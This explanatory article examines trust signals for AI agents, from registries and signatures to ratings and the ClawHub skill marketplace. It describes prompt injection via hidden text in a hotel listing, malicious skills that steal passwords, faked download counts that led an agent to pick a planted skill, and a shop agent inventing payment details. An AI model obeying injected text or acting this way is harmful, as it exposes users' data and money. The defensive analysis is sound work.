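# Trust signals for AI agents, from registration to outcome review

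## What a trust signal is and why users look for one

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as using tools, browsing websites or making payments, with limited supervision. For example, a chatbot might suggest a hotel and leave the booking to the user, while an agent opens the hotel's website, fills in the form and pays.

A trust signal is visible information about an agent that a person or program uses to judge whether to rely on it. Examples are a verified developer name, a security scan, a certificate, a request for approval, a record of what the agent did and a rating from earlier clients. Programs may use these signals too because agents increasingly pass work to other agents. An unreliable agent may have several signals, and a reliable one may have none.

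### One trip, four stages

Suppose a family wants a household agent to book four days in Lisbon for under €1,200. For this family, the agent's lifecycle has four stages.

1. **Registration.** The developer lists the agent in a registry, a directory that holds an identifier, a description and often a status for each entry. The family may never look at it. Later signals depend on it all the same, because a certificate or a rating is worth little if nobody can tell which agent it belongs to.
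2. **Selection.** The family compares a few travel agents by download count, scan result, certification badge and star rating, and picks one. It has no experience of its own to go on yet.
3. **Running.** The agent searches, compares and pays. The signals here concern single actions. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay.
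4. **Review.** The agent reports that the trip is booked. The family can compare the action trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent did, with the airline's own confirmation. It may then leave a rating, which the next family will see at selection.

### Why delegation creates the need

Psychologists often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. It fits the Lisbon trip well, because a family that could watch every step and undo any of them would have little need to trust the agent.

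A family that uses an agent to book a trip can't practically check every page the agent opens. There may be dozens, and checking them all would use up the time that delegation was meant to save. The family also can't undo some of the agent's actions. It can ignore bad advice about a flight, but it can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week or take back a passport scan sent to a stranger.

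The provider, meanwhile, knows how often test bookings failed, which model the agent runs on, and whether a hotel chain pays commission, while the family does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates and labels as one way to bridge it, because a provider can use them to reveal what kind of provider it is.

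Agents can go wrong even when the developer means no harm. In an early trial in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop for a month. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent invented payment details, priced goods below cost and gave unwarranted discounts to customers who talked it into them. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the family still can't see directly how much its own agent has improved.

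### What holds people back

Many people in industry and government argue that adoption depends on trust. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that high-stakes purchases by agents will keep stalling until merchants and banks can verify who authorised them. He compares this verification to the browser padlock, which gave early online shoppers a reason to type in a card number. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards and so has a stake in the answer. Britain's competition regulator made a milder claim, telling businesses that customers who lack confidence in AI services are less likely to use them. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) summarises its guidance.

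Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI about their willingness to delegate tasks to it. Each respondent rated one task from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 ratings. For the main question, respondents supposed that an AI system could handle the task from start to finish and said how much of it they would hand over. Across all tasks, 16% of answers were "none", 15% were "the entire amount", and the rest fell in between. Respondents were willing to hand over the most in travel, with a mean of 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the least in mental health, with a mean of 1.51.

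The researchers also asked how much respondents trusted an AI agent, a human worker or a human-AI team to do each task. On a five-point scale, agents averaged 3.02, human workers 3.41 and teams 3.43. Trust predicted the wish to delegate better than anything else they measured. Other factors being equal, respondents who rated the agent one point higher wanted about 0.47 points more automation. Privacy concern had no independent association with the wish to delegate. Respondents rated imagined tasks in one sitting, and most of them liked AI, so the ratings don't show whether trust makes people want to delegate or the reverse.

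These findings also relate only indirectly to trust signals. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted some automation to describe, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. They read the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly included a right of review, approval or override, and 3.3% included a request for sources, reasons or confirmation that an action had happened. One respondent wanted a subscription agent to show proof of the cancellation. Most people did not mention evidence, though the question did not ask them to.

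Those who refused automation could pick reasons from a list, such as the seriousness of a mistake or the wish for human judgment, but the paper doesn't report how many chose each one. Smaller and less neutral sources do give figures on people's concerns. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports the worries of 20 students before they first used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to files and accounts. Fifteen named security and unintended actions, 14 privacy and 13 accuracy. A guide for companies from Wharton (2026), the business school, focuses on perceived competence, trust and handing over control. It attributes 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI to concerns about control, such as being unable to audit what an agent did.

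In October 2026, SEON, which sells fraud prevention, asked 2,026 US adults what would raise their trust in AI agents. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 50% said human support when something goes wrong, 42% the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% strong identity verification, while 23% said nothing would. The two most common answers were remedies, and only the third was a signal in the sense used here. SEON also claims that 68% of adults use an agent every week, but many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents, since Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have ever used a major AI tool.

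Survey answers about trusting AI to act for people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults what they would never trust AI to do, and 68% chose acting on their behalf without their review of each action. In 2026, the marketing agency Croud reported that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026). Someone who pictures an AI acting freely in her name is judging something different from someone who pictures it reordering washing powder. The size of the stakes explains part of the gap. When YouGov listed specific tasks for an AI to do without human oversight, no more than 28% of respondents approved of any one task. Negotiating a major purchase and handling calls and messages both reached that figure.

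### The rival view

Others hold that people take up agents without waiting for verification and come to trust them by using them. Their main example is OpenClaw. According to *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026), millions of people began using it and gave it access to their accounts with no metrics, infrastructure or laws to protect them. Chris Riley, who runs the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on moving personal data between services, does not find this reassuring and calls for institutions that test agents on the public's behalf. Still, the episode counts against the claim that adoption cannot come before verification.

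In surveys, too, people who use AI more tend to trust it more. The research organisation NORC asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. In a YouGov poll, 34% of people who use AI to find recipes would rule out letting an agent shop for them, compared with 56% of the general population. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve more of its actions automatically as they gain experience.

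NORC concludes that use and trust reinforce each other, but its figures would look the same if trusting people simply used AI more. The figures also concern information, which is easier to disregard than a purchase. By NORC's count, the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from about half in April 2025 to 38% in November. In a YouGov survey that December, 21% said their trust in AI had risen over the past year and 25% said it had fallen. Use therefore spread while average trust stayed about the same. The dispute is over whether trust comes before use and whether people need much trust to start, and these surveys cannot separate the two questions.

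### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

How much people trust an agent can differ from how much they should. Schlicker and colleagues built their Trustworthiness Assessment Model around this gap. They define actual trustworthiness as the degree to which a system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task, and perceived trustworthiness as that person's estimate of it.

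Actual trustworthiness therefore varies from user to user, even for the same software. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the system is trustworthy for the one with light skin but not for the one with dark skin. Likewise, an AI travel agent that finds the cheapest flights but ignores wheelchair access may work well for some families but be useless to a family that needs that access.

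Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly. People infer it from cues, which is the model's word for pieces of evidence about the system, trust signals among them. Four things determine whether the inference comes out right:

- **Relevance.** The cue has to correlate with actual trustworthiness. A success rate on real bookings does, a famous brand only weakly.
- **Availability.** The user must be able to get at the cue. A provider may keep its failure rate to itself.
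- **Detection.** The user has to notice it. A test report behind a faint link is available and goes unread.
- **Utilisation.** The user has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight.

Problems can arise at any of the four. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns about prominent cues that sway users without reflecting the system's real qualities. Some of Wharton's advice to companies comes close to recommending such cues, including giving the agent a name, describing it as "learning", and using precise figures even where round ones would be easier. These may raise adoption, but they don't make the agent better at its job. Signals can also fail by having little effect. Tausch and colleagues found that seals on an automated investment adviser barely changed people's trust in it.

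People treat their own experience as a cue, and they tend to give it too much weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which lay users relied more on a few of their own trials than on results from large-scale tests. An agent that botches one booking in a hundred will complete ten bookings without a mistake about 90% of the time, and one that botches one in a thousand will do so about 99% of the time. Ten good bookings will make a family confident in either agent but barely help them tell which is more reliable.

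One party's assessment can also become another party's cue. For example, an auditor examines an agent and issues a certificate, a marketplace displays the certificate, a journalist recommends the agent in an article, and a family reads it. Much of what looks like independent confirmation may therefore rest on a single inspection and repeat any mistake in it.

The aim of trust signals is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. Overtrust leads people to leave a poor agent unsupervised, while undertrust leads them to reject a good one or check its work unnecessarily. A signal that raises trust in every agent by the same amount will help some users and harm others. Even when trust is calibrated, people who trust a system highly may still do a task themselves if a mistake would be serious enough.

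### When a signal carries information

Economists have a test for whether a signal should change anyone's mind. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why employers pay attention to degrees. An informative signal must cost an unreliable provider more than it gains from having the signal, and cost a reliable provider no more than it gains. In symbols, with C for cost and G for gain:

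C(reliable) ≤ G(reliable), and C(unreliable) > G(unreliable)

Suppose a certification badge would bring the provider of any AI travel agent €50,000 in extra business. A provider with a sound product can pass the audit for €20,000, so it gains by getting the badge. A provider with an unsound product would have to rebuild it first, at a total cost of €120,000, so it does better without the badge. Customers can therefore treat a provider's badge as evidence that its product is sound. If the certifier instead charged everyone €20,000 and checked nothing, both providers would buy the badge, and it would show only that they had €20,000. The gain from a badge matters as much as its cost. A fraudster who plans to empty customers' accounts may earn far more from a badge than an honest firm does, so a cost that deters careless developers may not deter a fraudster.

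In practice the two groups rarely separate cleanly, and the question becomes how many unsound agents get through. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Suppose that 90% of agents are sound and that a badge goes to 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Then:

P(sound | badge) = (0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.855 / 0.915 ≈ 93%

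Seeing the badge raised the family's confidence from 90% to 93%. If only 5% of unsound agents get the badge, the same calculation gives 0.855 / 0.860, or about 99%. The difference is easier to see by counting agents in a market of 1,000.

| | Lax badge | Strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agents with the badge (of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Unsound agents with the badge (of 100) | 60 | 5 |
| Chance that an agent with the badge is sound | 93% | 99% |
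| Chance that an agent without the badge is sound | 53% | 32% |

The step from 93% to 99% cuts the share of unsound agents among those with a badge from about one in 15 to one in 172. The absence of even the lax badge is quite informative (bottom row), because nearly all sound agents have it. The two badges differ in the pass rate among unsound agents, but they may look identical on the screen, and a user who sees only the badge can't tell what that rate is.

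### Signatures and injected instructions

Many signals for agents rest on digital signatures. A signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the data to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If someone changes the family's spending limit from €1,200 to €12,000, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed the data and that the data has not changed since. It does not show whether the key's holder is honest, or who the holder is, which takes a separate record linking keys to names. Shikiar's padlock has the same limit. It confirms an encrypted connection to whoever controls the web address, even if that is a dishonest shop.

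An attacker can use prompt injection to change what an agent does without touching its credentials, by placing text where the agent will read it. The AI model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. For example, a hotel listing might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any booking agent to send the guest's passport number to some address. The agent may obey even if its developer is honest, its certificate is genuine and every signature is valid. Descriptions and reviews are also text, so when an agent does the selecting, an attacker can hide instructions in the trust signal itself.

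### Four questions for any signal

Four questions bring out most of what a signal is worth.

- **What is the claim?** "Verified" may mean that someone confirmed an email address, or that someone tested the agent on a thousand bookings.
- **Who issues it?** The developer, a marketplace, an auditor and a past customer know different things and have different reasons to shade the truth.
- **How can someone check it?** A program can check a signature in an instant. A statement such as "we take security seriously" offers nothing to check.
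- **What does it cost to fake?** This is the signalling condition again, from the point of view of someone with a bad agent to sell.

The five-star average on the family's chosen travel agent is a claim that earlier clients were satisfied, issued by those clients or whoever controls their accounts. To check it, the family would need proof that each rater had booked a trip. Without that proof, someone could fake the average by opening new accounts, which may cost almost nothing.

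## Registering an agent under a verifiable name

The simplest way to give an agent a public name is to publish a file about it. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, this file is called the Agent Card. The owner lists the agent's name, provider, skills and web address in a format other programs can read, and nobody else has to confirm this information.

Suppose a family wants a refund for a broken suitcase from Kestrel Bags, a fictional shop that handles refunds through an AI agent. The family's own agent has to find the refund agent and send it an order number and bank details. If it finds the refund agent's card, which gives that agent's address, on Kestrel's website, it can infer that whoever runs the website put it there. If it finds the card in a directory, a fraudster may have copied Kestrel's text and changed the address.

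### From a key pair to a public listing

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a registry that checks who controls a name before listing it. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain. They modelled the design on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. A root service keeps the list of approved registries, each registry lists agents, and resolvers answer searches. They built a prototype and tried it on Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen agent platform. Under their design, Kestrel would register its agent as follows.

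1. Kestrel's software generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It sends the registry the agent's identifier, refunds.kestrelbags.example, along with the public key and some metadata: the agent's name, version, web address, supported protocol and a description of what it can do.
3. The registry tests whether the applicant controls the domain, using a method that websites already use to obtain security certificates. It issues a random code, the applicant places the code in the domain's DNS records, and the registry looks for it there. An applicant who cannot edit those records fails, and the registry rejects the request.
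4. The registry puts the metadata into a standard format and forms the agent's public name by adding its own approved ending to the identifier. With the researchers' example ending, the result is refunds.kestrelbags.example.atiagent.cn.
5. It ties this name to the public key, the version number and two certificates. Agents in the same organisation or platform use one certificate to recognise each other. Outsiders rely on the other, which traces back to a public certificate authority.
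6. It writes evidence of the registration to a transparency log, a record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. It then publishes the DNS records and two files. The capability card resembles an Agent Card with an online status and an expiry date. The trust card adds the certificates' fingerprints (short codes computed from their contents), references to the log and the agent's trust level.

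The log can't stop a dishonest registry from swapping in a different key for Kestrel's agent, but Kestrel or anyone else watching the log could notice. An agent without a domain can register under another identifier, such as a public key. The registry can then ask it to sign a fresh message, but the signature does not identify the company behind the agent.

### Looking the agent up

To find a refund agent, the household agent asks a resolver for one by name or by the ability it needs. The resolver periodically copies the root's list of approved registries and the cards those registries publish, and searches its own copy. It drops expired agents, agents with revoked registrations, agents from registries that have lost their approval, and agents that do not support the level of authentication the search requires. The household agent receives the remaining candidates and checks their evidence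 itself before connecting.

At the basic level, the household agent checks both of the refund agent's certificates, and the two agents authenticate each other as they open an encrypted connection. At the enhanced level, it also compares the certificate's fingerprint with the entry in the transparency log. At the advanced level, it also checks digitally signed DNS records that tie the name to the certificate's key, which can catch a certificate that an authority issued to the wrong party.

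Because the resolver works from a copy, it receives a revocation only when it next synchronises. Zhang and colleagues do not say how often it synchronises. If a thief took Kestrel's private key at noon and Kestrel revoked the registration at one o'clock, a resolver that synchronised once a day could keep recommending the stolen identity until the next morning.

### What the test measured

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a registration took 58 milliseconds on average and a lookup took 25. The slowest 1% of registrations took at least 153 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of lookups took at least 165. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registration requests and 29,000 lookups a second without slowing noticeably. At that registration rate, a registry could list a billion agents in about 15 hours, so computing capacity is unlikely to limit such a system. On the open internet, the domain check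 may take much longer because DNS changes can take minutes to become visible.

The paper reports no attempts to attack the system, such as registering an agent under somebody else's domain or placing a false description in a resolver's index. The case for the design's security therefore rests only on its structure, and it depends on honest registries and a competent root.

In 58 milliseconds, the registry can confirm a code in a DNS record, but it can't check whether the agent calculates refunds correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe outputs or misuse its tools, and they recommend also monitoring its behaviour.

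### The tiers in AGTP-TRUST

In the *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST), Hood (2026) proposes a way to label how strong the evidence for an agent's identity is. AGTP-TRUST is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not endorsed it. Version 03 dates from October 2026 and expires in May 2027.

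Hood sorts agents into three tiers. A Tier 1 agent has passed one of three checks at registration. Its owner can prove control of a domain, much as in Zhang and colleagues' design, the registering platform can enter the agent's record in a transparency log, or the owner can prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Agents need Tier 1 to make payments or work with other organisations. In Tier 2, the owner only states which organisation the agent belongs to. The listing must carry the warning "verification-incomplete", and the agent may do little more than look up documents unless it obtains a separate certificate. Tier 3 is for experiments and stays out of the public registry.

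Hood treats the three Tier 1 paths as equally strong, which is debatable. An entry in a log shows that a record exists and that nobody has altered it since. The domain check also shows that the applicant controls a name people may already know, which Hood does not require on the log path. However, every Tier 1 agent needs a package with a valid certificate chain, so the log is not its only evidence.

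A second weakness is how a server reports the tier. If the server's operator has declared a tier in the agent's identity document, Hood gives that declaration priority over the registration record. The server then attaches the tier to its responses, and Hood allows the other party to act on it without opening the document. A party that does so is relying on the operator's own claim, much as it would with an Agent Card.

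The table compares what a fraudster would need in order to pass as Kestrel's refund agent.

| Listing | Evidence behind it | What a fraudster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Agent Card | Kestrel's own statement | A copy of the card with a different address |
| AGTP-TRUST, Tier 2 | Kestrel's own statement, with a warning | The same statement, with the same warning |
| AGTP-TRUST, Tier 1 by domain | A check of Kestrel's DNS records | Control of those records, or a dishonest platform |
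| Zhang and colleagues' registry | The same kind of check, two certificates and a log entry | Control of those records, the agent's private key, or a dishonest registry |

AGTP-TRUST also includes a trust score from 0 to 1, which describes the agent's behaviour and is independent of its tier. A verified agent with a bad record might score 0.30 and an unverified one with a good record 0.85. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood compares the issuers to credit bureaus and lets them choose the formula, so two issuers may give the same agent different scores. The issuer signs the score together with the time it was calculated, which prevents anyone from presenting an old score as new.

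Hood recommends that a score be at most 30 seconds old when someone relies on it for a purchase, but it allows up to five minutes between updates for purchasing agents. An issuer that updated every five minutes would have a fresh enough score only a tenth of the time. Hood also does not yet specify how to calculate the part of the score that covers past behaviour, or how to withdraw Tier 1 status from an agent whose owner has lost the domain.

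### What Kestrel's registration proves

Suppose the household agent finds refunds.kestrelbags.example in a registry like the one Zhang and colleagues built, and every check succeeds. It has good evidence that whoever controlled Kestrel's domain at registration listed this agent, that the agent it has reached holds the registered key, and that the listing had not expired or lost its approval when the resolver last synchronised. This is useful if the family already trusts Kestrel and knows its web address, because a fraudster can no longer collect their bank details simply by copying the agent's card.

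Registration does not show that the agent is competent or that the shop, Kestrel, is honest. A registered agent may still refund €19 for a €190 suitcase, and Kestrel may have instructed it to steer every customer towards a voucher. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, William Zhang, a digital specialist at the World Bank, compares the problem to hosting a party, where the host checks who the teenagers are before letting them in but still has to watch what they do in the house.

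A fraudster would find it hard to take over Kestrel's DNS records, but a lookalike domain such as kestrelbags-refunds.example might cost only ten or twenty euros, and its owner would properly pass the domain check. The prototype also reviews names, which takes 4 milliseconds on average, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain whether this catches lookalikes. A family that searches for "Kestrel refund" and picks the first verified result could still end up with the fraudster.

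When the household agent requests a refund on order 4471, Kestrel may be able to confirm which agent is asking, but not whether the customer who placed the order sent that agent.

### How often anyone checks

These designs help only if the other party checks the evidence. Programs usually identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software and that anyone can copy. Few agents offer stronger proof. In *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, describes sending requests to 698,214 websites while falsely using the name of ChatGPT's browsing agent. About 79.7% of the sites let the request through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that this agent uses, so the sites could have detected the imitation by comparing addresses.

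DataDome's test doesn't quite support its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor. Many public pages are open to every visitor, and the 79.7% would include sites that check nobody because they have nothing to protect. A fairer measure would be the number of sites that refuse an anonymous program but admit one that claims to be ChatGPT, which DataDome does not report.

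A false name matters most where a site relaxes its rules for well-known agents. DataDome says sites commonly do this and attackers exploit it. In one case, an apparent surge of shoppers from ChatGPT turned out to be bots copying product pages at 22 requests a second. In early 2026, the company counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's agent and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility*. DataDome profits from alarm about such numbers, but the weakness is easy to confirm because changing a user-agent string takes one line of code.

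One remedy is for agents to sign their requests. Web Bot Auth, one of several protocols for this, lets a site check the signature to confirm which provider sent the request. DataDome points out that an agent under an attacker's control would still pass this check.

### United's block

A website can also refuse an agent whose identity is not in doubt. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced restrictions on third-party AI agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, an agent now needs written permission to search, book or buy on United's website or app, even if a person approves each step. United was not yet working with any such agent. It may cancel bookings that agents make, but not those made before the announcement. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* explains that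 travellers can't get around the rule by sharing a login.

United gave security as its main reason. It warned that shared logins can expose personal information and that agents may make unintended purchases or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also argued that only a person can properly confirm at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt offers a commercial explanation, that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, or the cost of answering large numbers of automated flight searches. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also said he does not want "another middleman".

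Better identification would resolve only some of these objections. An agent with its own credentials would not need the customer's password, but it would still be a middleman.

United has not explained how it detects agents. An agent that works through the customer's own browser and login can look much like the customer, and personal agents such as Meta's Muse publish no user-agent name for a website to block. The Wall Street Journal reported that United had found relatively few bookings by agents, which may mean that agents make few bookings or that United misses most of them. A ban also gives agents a reason to pass for people, since they lose access if they identify themselves.

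Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. Amazon has blocked Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

### Binding an agent to a person

Neither United nor Kestrel can easily tell whom an agent is working for. In November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed how well existing public systems could answer such questions. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

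Indicio, which sells digital credentials, proposes to bind each agent to a verified person. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes the company's example of a traveller named Sarah, whose agent redeems 120,000 of her frequent-flyer miles overnight. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked about a flight or someone hijacked the account. Under the proposal, a government, bank or airline would issue Sarah a signed digital credential, such as a digital version of her passport. She would use it to authorise her agent, and the agent would present that proof, signed with its own key, whenever it acted for her. The airline could then check who issued the credential, whether anyone had altered it and whom the agent was acting for.

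This would stop a stranger's agent from posing as Sarah's, but it would give less protection if her husband asked the household agent for a flight. The agent could present Sarah's genuine authorisation for a request she never made, unless she also had to consent to that particular redemption. Indicio advises businesses to ask for proof that the customer agreed to each action.

Identifying people also creates a privacy problem, which is Indicio's objection to central lists. If airlines, hotels and shops all had to check Sarah's agent against one list, the company running it would see every booking she made. It could also charge for each check, and if its system failed, her agent would be unable to act. Giving the agent one key to use everywhere would be little better, because businesses could compare records and follow her from site to site. Indicio instead proposes that Sarah disclose only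 what each task requires, over connections that businesses can't link to one another. Each business would keep a list of the issuers it trusts, such as passport offices, instead of a list of agents.

Indicio sells this alternative, but the objection is also a reasonable one against public registration. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the resolver's operator sees what each agent searches for, and the researchers list more private searching as future work. Kestrel wants customers to find its refund agent and loses nothing from a permanent public entry. For a household agent, the same entry and the same name at every shop would leave a record that others could trace. Public registration therefore suits agents that offer a service better than agents that represent a private person.

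One clear advantage of a central list is that a stolen or misbehaving agent can be turned off in one place. Indicio also promises instant revocation, but a business learns of it only by checking an up-to-date source. Eichholtzer compares a digital credential to a sealed letter of authority that a service can check without an internet connection, but a service that checks offline can't know if the credential was withdrawn an hour ago.

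In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, launched a focus group to work on common rules for trust and identity for people and AI agents. Its planned results include shared definitions, designs for identifying and finding agents, and security benchmarks for assessing agents continuously (ITU, 2026). Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the group, wants to avoid repeating the problems of digital identity for people, which still works poorly across borders.

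The group cannot issue binding standards, so it hands its reports to bodies that can. ITU scheduled its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris and the second for January 2027 in Geneva. Eichholtzer advises governments not to wait for the results. She suggests they pilot a single agent transaction in one public service, from granting the agent authority to withdrawing it.

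## Download counts and security scans on the ClawHub skill marketplace

A family can use registration to find out who runs an agent, but it has mostly popularity figures and scan results to go on when deciding which abilities to add. Users of the OpenClaw agent add abilities by installing skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. A skill for the Lisbon trip might contain instructions for finding airline confirmations in an inbox and copying the flights into a calendar.

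ClawHub is the public marketplace where people publish and find skills for OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 listings there on 22 June 2026, almost twice as many as three months earlier.

When the agent judges a skill relevant to a task, it loads the skill's instructions and follows them using its own access to the computer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user approves a skill only once. After that, the skill can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts, unless the agent's developer has confined it. The paper describes a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill for making GIF images also encrypted the user's files under the same approval.

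A listing on ClawHub shows the skill's owner, description, version history, download and star counts, and a summary of security scans, which leads to an audit page. On the audit page for a skill called Clawhub Top, for example, ClawHub explains that the scripts mainly print public rankings and that the promised daily Telegram message doesn't exist. It advises installing the skill only for local reports, then lists findings by scanner.

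Few people star or comment on skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.82% of listings named an owner, but 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. The median skill had 515 downloads, and the top tenth had 46.93% of all downloads. Of the skills they could read, 85.06% contained wording that suggests a sensitive ability, most often running commands or using the network. Their keyword rules can't confirm that a skill uses these abilities, but they do show how often a careful reader would have something to check.

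### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and office tools, often with hundreds of lines of plausible documentation. Many included instructions to install a supposed helper program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

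Download counts gave users little warning of malicious skills. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still on the site with 14,285 downloads between them. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users*, hightower6eu's skills alone had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Li and colleagues report that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills. It is therefore unclear how many of these downloads came from deceived users rather than the attackers.

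Tests by a security researcher and a security company show how easily download counts could be inflated. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, whose title uses OpenClaw's earlier names, researcher Jamieson O'Reilly describes raising the count of his own test skill to over 4,000. ClawHub did not check for repeated downloads by the same person. It later added such checks, but *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let anyone bypass them. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook e-mail and calendars that also sent the user's name and network domain to the company. It then requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill rose to first place in its category. Real users ran it about 3,900 times in six days. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within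 a day.

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for e-mail and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's skill, citing its high score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. Letting an agent choose therefore gave no protection, because the agent relied on the same false number as a person would.

A download count is the marketplace's claim that other people downloaded the skill. Users can't check it, and before the fix it was very easy to fake. Even an accurate count has limited value, because most people who download a skill can't tell whether it also steals their passwords.

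Some evidence supports popularity as a trust signal. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found no critical security problem in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. Among the 3,984 skills they analysed, nearly all from ClawHub, 13.4% had at least one such problem. But they did not scan the rest of skills.sh, so the difference may be due to the marketplace rather than popularity. The researchers, who work at Snyk, which makes a scanner, still advise against treating popularity as a proxy for security. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026.

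Xiong and Zhang tested whether popularity predicts which skills stay on ClawHub. In their March data, the skills that stayed had fewer downloads than those that disappeared. In their June data, the skills that stayed had more downloads overall, but fewer among the older listings. Skills disappear for many reasons besides being harmful, so this is only indirect evidence about harm. It suggests that the meaning of a rule such as "prefer skills with over 1,000 downloads" would soon change.

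### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

The first count of malicious skills on ClawHub comes from *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace with help from its own OpenClaw agent, and a researcher validated every finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

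| Count | Date in 2026 | What the researchers examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then listed | 341 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub's history | 76 |
| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's history, including removed skills | 1,184 |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 |

The counts of malicious skills differ partly because they were made on different dates. VirusTotal (2026), a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, had analysed 314 skills from the account hightower6eu by 2 February and judged all of them malicious. Three days later, Antiy attributed 677 skills to the same account. ClawHub was also growing, so Koi's updated count of malicious skills was more than twice its first, even though their share of all skills fell from 12% to less than 8%.

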